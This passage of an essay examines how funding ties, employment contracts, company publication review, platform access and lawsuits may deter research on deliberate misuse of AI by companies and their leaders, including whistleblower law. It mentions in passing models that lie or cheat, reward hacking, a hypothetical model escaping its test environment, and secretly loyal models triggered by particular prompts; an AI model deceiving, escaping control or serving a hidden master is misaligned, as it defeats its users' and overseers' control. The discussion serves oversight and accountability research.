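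The survey didn't ask about research on misconduct by companies, so the low score for career damage doesn't show that such research is safe. But the difference in cost between studying models and studying people does affect it. Finke and Casper could measure corporate loyalty by questioning models, while De Freitas and colleagues needed thousands of people to show that manipulative farewells change what users do. A shortage of money for human studies will therefore hold back research on commercial misuse even if no funder objects to the subject.

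Bo and colleagues also argue that the wording of grant calls discourages some proposals before anyone writes them. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which both mainly sought technical work. This is a plausible interpretation, but they didn't compare the applications that different calls attracted. The closest thing to direct evidence in the interviews is a doctoral student who planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, but the student was trying to satisfy an adviser, not a funder.

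A funder could cheaply test whether caution keeps researchers from proposing studies of its conduct. It could send half of the eligible researchers its usual call for proposals and the other half a version that explicitly welcomes such studies. If the second version drew many more of these proposals, the researchers had been holding them back.

### Philanthropists with ties to AI companies

Foundations and private donors can pay for work that companies won't, but some have their own ties to AI companies. It is hard to find out who funds work on power concentration. 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million. The other funding it knew of was available privately, so outsiders can't check those donors' interests.

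Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given away more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety, according to *Đợt IPO kỷ lục của Anthropic làm dấy lên kỳ vọng*, an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Its biggest funder is Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports these ties and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

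Coefficient's ties to Anthropic through a marriage and a former job don't show that it avoids subjects that would embarrass the company. To find out, somebody would have to compare its grants and refusals with those of a funder without such ties. But researchers funded by Coefficient deserve this kind of scrutiny if researchers funded by Google do.

Much more money may soon come from Anthropic's shareholders. The company went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. About 5,300 employees could also donate shares, and Báo Quảng Ninh reports that Anthropic matches such donations with shares of its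 own. A thousandth of the founders' pledge would be 28 times the size of the public grant round for work on power concentration.

Most of this money has been promised but not yet given. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after the listing. KSL cites Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have given away their fortunes. Donors may also prefer global health or animal welfare to anything about AI.

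The value of these promises depends on how well Anthropic does. Early in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. That figure had roughly tripled by the time of the listing. A charity that hopes for some of this money therefore has an interest in Anthropic's share price, even if it has never spoken to anyone at the company. Its staff might hesitate to publish evidence of misconduct at Anthropic even if no donor asks them to keep quiet. The interest weakens once a donor has sold the shares and handed over the cash. Research funds could encourage this by refusing to hold shares in AI companies.

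OpenAI's staff have some of the same opportunities. In November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months, the company let current and former employees donate shares (Storyboard18, *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay*, 2025). A restructuring completed the month before had reduced the claim that OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has on the company's future profits. As long as the foundation keeps any such claim, it will have more to give when OpenAI does well. An applicant who wants to study misuse by OpenAI's leaders therefore has reason to seek funding elsewhere.

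Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good, accept that a funder could drop somebody who criticises it, but think this happens less often and does less harm than people fear. They also think silence does more damage than people notice. They argue that even a critic who expects to lose a grant should publish, because other donors can respond only if they see both the criticism and the funder's refusal.

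This is good advice for somebody who can return to a well-paid software job, but it is much harder to follow for a researcher with one large funder and no other career. One person who had dismissed such fears as irrational reconsidered after applying to an organisation committed to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The organisation rejected the applicant, who had publicly criticised longtermism, for not being convinced of it. One case proves little, and an organisation may reasonably prefer people who share its aims. But nobody can measure how often funders punish criticism while most potential critics keep quiet.

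### What company money pays for

Defenders of company funding can reply that it supports work nobody else would pay for. Chesterman and Loy (2026) note in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the American government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation between companies and academics, because collaborations give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and help turn academic ideas into products.

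The defence of company funding is strongest where a company and the public want the same thing, such as a model that won't help terrorists. It is weak for research on deliberate misuse by companies, which they have the least reason to fund. Company money could still help indirectly if it freed other funders to pay for the research companies avoid, but those funders would have to notice that this research was neglected and choose to support it.

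A tie to a company doesn't prove bias. Mohamed Abdalla co-wrote a paper comparing Big Tech to Big Tobacco, although he had been an intern at Google and so would have had a tie to Big Tech under the paper's broader definition. Ngo drew on his research at OpenAI and still counted law-breaking corporations among the threats. People with ties can write critically about companies, but these examples don't show how many others decided against it, because those people left no paper to cite.

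A funding tie alone justifies checking a result but not dismissing it. The most useful check is for someone without the tie to repeat the work. Anyone who can afford the model queries can repeat a study like Finke and Casper's, and if they get the same results, it matters very little who paid for the original.

### Disclosure and pooled funds

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post complete funding information and all past affiliations online. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals ask authors, editors and reviewers about their interests several times during publication, keep a shared database of the answers, and retract papers whose authors fail to disclose. In a later study, they suggest that independent authors replace the usual "no competing interests" with a statement that they have not taken money from, worked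 for or collaborated with any social media company. A false statement of that kind would be much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

Such rules need someone to enforce them, because public records are too incomplete to rely on instead. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Even with better enforcement, disclosure would apply only to research that exists. If nobody gets money to study whether a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in an AI model, there is no paper to attach a declaration to. Funders would have to disclose as well, for instance by publishing the subjects of rejected applications without the applicants' names.

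A pooled fund is meant to separate donors from funding decisions. Several companies or philanthropists pay into it and an independent panel picks the projects, so a single donor can't easily punish an applicant. This separation can fail. The tobacco industry's research council served the whole industry and had distinguished scientists as advisers, but lawyers usually decided what to fund. A fund for research on AI companies would need a panel the donors can't replace and money they can't take back. Even then, if all the donors disliked the same subject, they could decline to renew the fund. A compulsory levy on developers would prevent that, but a legislature would have to pass it over the companies' objections.

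Governments could also fund this research directly. Chesterman and Loy welcome public computing facilities such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which let academics do research without a company's hardware. They also warn that governments can use research funding to discipline universities, and that the United States has recently done so. This especially matters for research on power concentration, which has to cover heads of state as well as companies. A ministry might readily fund a study of what a chief executive could do with an obedient AI workforce, but be much more reluctant to fund one about a president. Researchers who want to study both should avoid depending on either companies or the state for most of their money.

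## How employment shapes what researchers say

An employee who accuses her company of meaning harm could lose her salary, her shares and perhaps some friends, whereas an outside researcher who loses a company grant still has a job. The employee is also much more likely to have evidence. For example, a safety researcher at the company whose chatbot pleads with lonely users might have read the internal report on how it harms them.

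Her contract almost certainly has a confidentiality clause that forbids her to disclose what she learns at work, so she can't quote the report in a paper or tell outside researchers that their results match the company's. Such clauses have an ordinary purpose, since a company could hardly show its plans to staff who were free to publish them, but they cover evidence of misconduct as well as trade secrets.

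When a researcher leaves an AI company, it may ask her to sign a non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticise it. This goes further than confidentiality because it also covers opinions she forms from public information. Years later, she could break the promise by telling a journalist that a published study of manipulative chatbots made her old managers look bad.

The company can use equity to pressure her to sign. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which "vest" once an employee has worked long enough to earn them. If the company can cancel vested shares or stop her from selling them, refusing to sign could cost her pay for work she has already done. Even without a threat, she has a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal would make her shares worth less.

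The hope of a future job can influence researchers who have never signed an agreement with an AI company. A doctoral student who wants to work at a leading AI company may choose a thesis its managers would like. Some people in AI safety allege that their colleagues defend the big companies because they own shares in them or want to be someone those companies would hire. Nobody seems to have measured how common this behaviour is.

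Friendship can change what a researcher believes as well as what she says. If she has lunch every day with the manager who kept the pleading, and knows him to be kind and conscientious, she will think an accident more likely than intent. She may be right, because she knows him and outsiders don't. But she will probably ask for more evidence against him than she would against a stranger.

The best evidence about how employment affects what researchers say concerns contracts, because contracts sometimes leak. Researchers' hopes and friendships may influence them more, but these rarely leave a record.

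### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024. In an opinion article, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that he had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his right to warn the public about the technology. He risked the money by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

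The case shows that at least one AI company used pay that employees had already earned to discourage criticism. It doesn't show how many people signed and then kept quiet about something important. It also doesn't show that OpenAI had misconduct to hide, since employers in many industries ask departing staff for similar promises. Press attention solved the problem for Kokotajlo, but someone leaving a less famous company couldn't count on getting that attention.

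In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. The signers could describe the agreements from experience, but 13 people are too few to show how common the problem was.

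It is less clear how widespread such agreements are now. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements have a chilling effect, but describes the companies' use of them as "alleged".

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody could prove retaliation, yet they present the case as part of a continuing pattern, which assumes that it was retaliation. The timing makes retaliation somewhat more likely but doesn't prove it, because raising objections before a launch is part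 of a safety executive's job. Her former colleagues may have become more cautious whatever the reason was, since most of them can't know it either.

### California's whistleblower rules

California already protected employees who report violations of the law to the authorities or to somebody at work who can act on them. SB 53 added protection for some reports of dangers that are still legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group might include only a few members of a safety team or a large part of the staff, and a court may have to decide.

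A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
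- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will hesitate to report a danger because they can't tell whether it is large enough to qualify. A risk of 49 deaths would seem not to, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

The law also bars companies from adopting or enforcing a policy or contract that stops employees from making these reports, according to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused couldn't lawfully prevent a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general. But SB 53 doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when danger is imminent, so it offers little to an employee who wants to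 publish a paper or talk to a journalist.

The law doesn't protect some of the people who test models. AI companies often hire contractors to look for weaknesses in their models, but an analysis by the California State Assembly lists removing contractors from the bill's protections among the changes made to it. The law also applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. More may have passed the threshold since, but the makers of companion apps probably haven't.

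The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company more, because an employee who wins can recover damages. The law also shifts the burden of proof towards the employer, which would help an employee who disputes the reason for their dismissal.

### The federal bill

No federal law yet protects AI employees specifically. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties proposed one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would only need to reasonably believe that she was reporting one of these, and the danger wouldn't have to be illegal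 or catastrophic.

The bill covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Someone whose employer retaliated could get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights, and the ban on retaliation extends to the terms of "post-employment", which might include a former employee's shares. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but doesn't mention the press, the public or outside researchers.

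Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July and that the Senate still hadn't begun debate by early November.

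If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to push for laws on the safety of advanced AI, but considers the outcome uncertain because a Republican president can veto them.

### A leader's lawful but harmful use of a model

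Both texts cover crimes by a company's leaders better than lawful harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any attack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit. Those acts are crimes, so an employee who reasonably believes that her employer is committing one can still report it under California's older law. But she would have much less protection if the chief executive's instructions broke no law.

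The table applies the two sets of rules to an employee's reports to the authorities. No court has yet decided cases like these, so the answers are guesses based on the wording of the rules.

| What the employee reports | Does California law protect her? | Would the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive orders a model to attack a rival's computers | Yes, because it is a crime | Yes, because it is a crime |
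| He has a model secretly trained to favour him | Perhaps, if it breaks a law or the company's published safety framework | Perhaps, if it endangers national security |
| Managers keep a chatbot that pleads with distressed users | Only if it breaks a law | Perhaps, if it endangers public health |
| A model is slightly too kind about its maker | Only if it breaks a law | Probably only if it breaks a federal law |

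The secret loyalty is the most complicated case. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. If a company's framework promised that several people must approve every change to a model, and the chief executive avoided that check, any employee could report him. If the framework covered only hackers and disgruntled staff, he would have broken no promise. A company's choice of threat model can therefore affect what its employees may safely report.

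An employee might also argue that a secretly loyal model evades its user's control. A government running such a model would believe it was in charge while the model served someone else. But the employee would still need to show reasonable cause to believe that this could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model that gradually gave its owner political influence would be very hard to fit into that definition.

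The federal bill suits the chatbot case better because its wording comes close to describing knowing indifference. A company that knows its product is making vulnerable people ill, and leaves it alone because the product makes money, has failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Under the bill, the employee would also not have to prove what her managers wanted.

However, even the bill's supporters tend to illustrate it with threats other than deliberate misuse by the company. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model would break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. That is a good reason to pass the bill, but in that case the company and the employee both wanted the model contained. An employee who reports that her chief executive is deliberately misusing a model can expect much more resistance.

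### What employees and academics write about

If employment explains why researchers neglect harm by companies, academics should write about it much more often than company staff do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this by comparing papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from a search of a research database for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and others came from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

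To find papers on safety and reliability, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", then had an OpenAI model check the results, which left 1,178 papers. Another OpenAI model sorted each paper into one of eight classes, including alignment, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment.

The most quoted finding comes from a separate keyword search of the whole collection. Strauss and colleagues looked for papers about high-stakes uses and problems of AI products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They split each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. About 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) fell into these areas. These percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, including those on making models faster,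 not just of safety research.

The difference is small. The companies produced 67 papers on these areas in just over five years, and would have produced about 93 at the universities' rate. Employment by an AI company can't fully explain the neglect, because people who work elsewhere neglect the same areas almost as much.

The comparison changes a good deal from one area to another:

| Area | University papers | Share of all university papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
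|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Commerce, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Academics wrote proportionally more about medicine and misinformation, while companies wrote twice as much about accuracy, perhaps because customers complain when a model makes things up. The two groups are nearly equal on behaviour and commerce, the topics closest to deliberate corporate misuse at the commercial scale. But companies wrote only six papers on behaviour, so one or two more would noticeably change the result. The behaviour keywords also include "reward-hacking", in which a model finds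 a loophole in its training, so some of those papers are probably about misalignment.

Strauss and colleagues didn't try to measure research on deliberate misuse by AI companies. Their class for risks after deployment includes commercial incentives that companies may build into products to increase engagement or profit, but it also includes people's use of models for ransomware and phishing. It doesn't record companies' intent, so a paper about a chatbot designed to be addictive would go into the same class as one about a chatbot that became addictive by accident. The 4% and 6% therefore cover related subjects, and research on deliberate misuse could be rarer still.

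The sample also misses relevant work, such as the study of manipulative farewells led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard, which isn't one of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, but they covered only 11 institutions.

A larger difficulty is that the two groups aren't really separate. Strauss and colleagues mention in a footnote that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. A professor who hopes to spend two years at Google DeepMind, or wants her students to get jobs there, has some of the same reasons for caution as an employee. A similar record in both groups could mean that employment has little effect, or that the prospect of employment affects both. It could also have different causes in each group, since academics can't see the data on real use that company staff can.

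The authors blame commercial incentives and an intellectual fashion. They argue that a focus on extreme future dangers spread from the companies to the universities, leading researchers to treat the model itself as the source of risk and overlook the business around it. This could explain why academics show the same gaps, but they don't test this. Safety and reliability made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities' (16% against 12%), so company researchers don't avoid safety in general.

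A better test would be to follow several hundred researchers who moved between universities and companies, and compare what each wrote before and after the move. If people wrote about persuasive chatbots at a university, stopped when they joined a company and started again when they left, employment would be a very likely reason. The comparison should go back several years before each move, because someone who hopes for a company job may become careful about what they write long before getting one.

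### Employees who speak in public

Many employees have publicly criticised the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, about 85 times as many as signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. These signatures are evidence against the claim that AI companies have frightened their staff into silence.

The letter, however, was about how fast companies develop AI. An employee can call for a slower pace without accusing her managers of bad faith, because competition may push well-meaning companies to hurry. Signing with others also protects her, since no company could easily dismiss everyone who signed. By contrast, an engineer who writes that her chief executive ordered a secret loyalty has to accuse one identifiable person, probably alone and with confidential evidence.

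Some researchers have resigned in public. They have less to fear from their managers afterwards, though they may still hold shares or want another job in the industry. People who have left don't necessarily criticise their employers' intentions. Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, warned about misalignment in The Guardian in September 2026. He argued that governments should protect people from out-of-control AI and said that current systems sometimes lie or cheat, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

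The Right to Warn signers came closer to criticising their employers' conduct, because they objected to agreements the companies had chosen to impose. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed came closer still, because she objected to a particular launch. If managers go ahead after a specific warning that turns out to be right, they can no longer claim that they didn't know.

Few employees accuse their leaders of intending harm, and a simpler reason may be that few of them believe it. Their silence is stronger evidence against an accusation when more of them would know if it were true. A decision to make a chatbot plead with lonely users would probably pass through product managers, engineers and testers, so it would be somewhat surprising if nobody ever mentioned it. A chief executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to him would tell as few people as possible, so the silence of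 a thousand other employees would be almost no evidence that he hadn't ordered it.

### Working from the inside

Employees who keep quiet in public may still be doing something useful. According to Legal 500, AI companies' staff are probably the people most aware of the technology's risks. A safety researcher who stays can read the test results and argue against a launch before anyone gets hurt. If she publishes an accusation instead, her managers will probably stop inviting her to meetings where she might have changed their minds.

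SB 53 gives this approach some support by requiring the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously through an internal channel. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report, and must update its board every quarter.

But the law doesn't specify who should run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees might not use it if it's run by an executive they may want to report. The company could also often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a few people knew the facts, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

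Internal persuasion works best against accidents and negligence, because managers who didn't want the harm will be grateful to hear about it. It works much less well when the harm is deliberate. At Volkswagen, a supervisor overruled the employees who objected to the cheating software. This one case doesn't show that internal objections usually fail, because objections that succeed prevent the scandals that would have made them public.

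The Volkswagen employee who told regulators the truth did so only after outsiders had measured the cars' emissions on the road. Outside research can similarly help AI employees. An employee who can't mention her company's internal report can still show her managers a published study of its chatbot and ask what they intend to do about it.

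## How publication rules, access and legal risk filter the work

Even a researcher who doesn't depend on a company for money or a job has to get evidence against it published, and other people can weaken that evidence before it appears. This happened to Edwin Sutherland's 1949 book *White Collar Crime*. Sutherland, a criminologist, had spent some 20 years gathering court and government commission decisions against 70 of the largest US corporations, but the published book named none of them.

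*Two generations of Sutherland's white-collar war crime data and beyond* (Galliher and Guess, 2008) reports that lawyers for the publisher, the Dryden Press, insisted on cutting the companies' names from Sutherland's book. The book called the companies' conduct crime, but courts had not technically convicted most of them of a crime, so the lawyers feared lawsuits. Indiana University, where Sutherland taught, also demanded cuts because it feared losing wealthy business donors. These fears could have led to the cuts without any company making a threat. The uncut edition (Sutherland, 1983) restored the names 34 years after the first edition.

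The cuts did little harm to the book's reputation. Leading criminologists considered it the most important work of its decade, and it stayed in print for more than 30 years. But readers couldn't check what Sutherland had written about any particular company. The court decisions already existed, so the lawyers were worried about him calling the conduct criminal. Similarly, a researcher today can publish a chatbot's bias score with little legal risk, but would risk much more by writing that the company had rigged the chatbot.

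### Review inside companies

People who work for an AI company normally need its permission to publish. The best-known dispute over this took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru said the company fired her for resisting, according to the New Statesman, a British magazine. Google said she had offered to resign and it had accepted. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models less biased and less wasteful.

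Bak-Coleman and colleagues later wrote that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but the paper had not yet been published. Asking an author to cover more of the literature is ordinary quality control. But the New Statesman mentions leaked documents in which Google encouraged its researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology, which is harder to explain that way.

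In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and making approval harder to get. Google said it remained committed to research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. Some staff also alleged that the company had held back results that made its own models look bad. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to delay a paper, but it wouldn't justify withholding results for that reason.

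In December 2025, Wired reported that economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning colleagues that its economic research team was turning into an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. That goal is reasonable for a company, but it would also make it easier to justify dropping a paper with discouraging findings.

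Company review can also discourage research before it starts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said that people who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project at all. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These recollections are anonymous, and nobody has published a list of refused papers to check them against. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly free to do research with no commercial use, though he suspects this has changed.

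A company can also avoid creating the evidence. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees alleged to Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about those children. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If a company never collects such data, proving later that its managers knew of the harm is much harder, so knowing indifference can look like negligence. But if a lawyer told researchers to stop looking because of what they would probably find, that advice would itself be evidence of knowledge.

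These disputes concerned the faults of language models, the quality of products and the effects of AI on jobs, not a company's intent to harm anyone. If papers on those subjects cause trouble, an employee has almost no chance of getting approval for one about her chief executive's misconduct. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such misconduct exists from the lack of company papers about it.

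### Terms of service and control of data

Outside researchers can publish without a company's approval, but they need access to its product or data. Social media companies have shown how much control this gives them. Some require researchers to delete their copies of any post the platform has removed, which protects users' privacy but also makes harmful posts look rarer than they were. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. Academics who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years, published several papers and then learned that the dataset lacked nearly half the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta omitted these users on purpose.

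A company can also change its product while researchers are studying it. During a study of the 2020 American election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms, and readers of the first papers didn't know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, because the election itself was a good reason for Meta to act, but the measures affected the results whatever the motive.

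Researchers who study chatbots are better off in one respect, because anyone can open an account and ask questions. But the terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries. Finke and Casper probably had little difficulty measuring corporate loyalty, since they asked ordinary questions about the news. Someone looking for a secret loyalty might have to send thousands of strange prompts to find the one that triggers it, which would look just like an attack to the company.

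In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer "safe harbours" for such work. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules on privacy and reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, so that a company wouldn't choose who scrutinises it.

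These safe harbour promises would help researchers show what a model does, including things its developer would rather hide. They would be much less help in showing why the model does it, because the training records and the managers' emails would stay inside the company. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, and a company whose leaders were misusing a model would have reason not to offer one, or to interpret "good faith" narrowly.

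### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Legal action can be expensive for a critic even if the critic wins. Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used data collected from the site to report a rise in hate speech under his ownership. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, after the group had spent months defending itself.

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised its plan to restructure. It issued these legal demands for documents or testimony as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought over the plan. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups, Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that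 the company wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin denied that Musk was funding Encode and said he thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

OpenAI's reason explains why it asked about money better than why it demanded messages to legislators. But lawyers routinely ask for more than they need. Whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone is itself a question about a company's intent, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

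The subpoena didn't silence Calvin. In 2026, he published a list of complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered at length, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But Calvin is a lawyer who campaigns for a living. The greater danger to research is that a subpoena could expose sources. A former employee who might tell an academic about an order from the chief executive will hesitate if the company can later demand the academic's messages.

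### A paper that reviewers called "conspiratorial"

Academic reviewers are another obstacle. The Grey Hoodie Project, a paper by the Abdallas, compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. One conference accepted it but, according to the New Statesman, academics at another rejected it as "conspiratorial".

That description is fair when a claim supposes a secret plan but ordinary incentives would explain the evidence just as well. It is even fairer when the author treats the lack of evidence as proof of how well the plotters hid it. The Abdallas do give readers some reason for suspicion, because they say they chose the tobacco comparison partly to exploit readers' "negative gut reaction" to it, and a reviewer could reasonably have objected to that.

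But the paper's counts of funded professors don't depend on there being a plot, and anyone can check them against the professors' CVs. Mohamed Abdalla told the New Statesman that when he was an intern at Google, he hadn't thought the company had a malicious plan, though the way it made decisions worried him.

Companies sometimes plan in secret, as the tobacco industry's files and Volkswagen's emails proved, so a reviewer can't dismiss a claim just because it alleges a plan. In October 2020, the month the Abdallas posted the first version of their paper, a leaked document showed that Google meant to use "academic allies" to resist new European competition rules. This is good evidence that Google wanted academics to help with its lobbying, but not that it changed anyone's research.

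A useful review would identify the sentence that goes too far and explain what evidence could support it. An author can't tell from the word "conspiratorial" alone whether to look for documents, weaken the claim or give up. The New Statesman quotes only that word, so the reviewers may well have given more guidance than the quotation suggests.

### Publishing without reviewers

Many AI safety researchers post their work on a public archive of papers or on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers, and submit it to journals or conferences later or not at all. Their main reason seems to be speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside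 universities why they avoided academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. None of them mentioned censorship, so self-publishing isn't evidence that journals suppress this work.

Self-publishing online suits research on deliberate misuse because no communications team or publisher's lawyer can remove anything. Readers can also question the authors directly. One reader asked about models' motives in a comment on *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a question that a journal's reviewers might have taken months to ask.

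Forum readers, however, tend to share the author's assumptions. A paper on scheming AI, quoted in Transformer, warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who all expect very powerful AI soon may read too much into what models do. The same danger exists in work on secret loyalties, where a few people wrote most of the main texts. Forums can also have gatekeepers. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. An economist or a lawyer who doubted the whole idea would find it hard to get in.

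Peer review is an unreliable remedy. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them paste papers into ChatGPT that a major conference has condemned the practice. DarkBench, which tests chatbots for manipulation, passed peer review even though its abstract claimed more about companies' intentions than its experiment could show.

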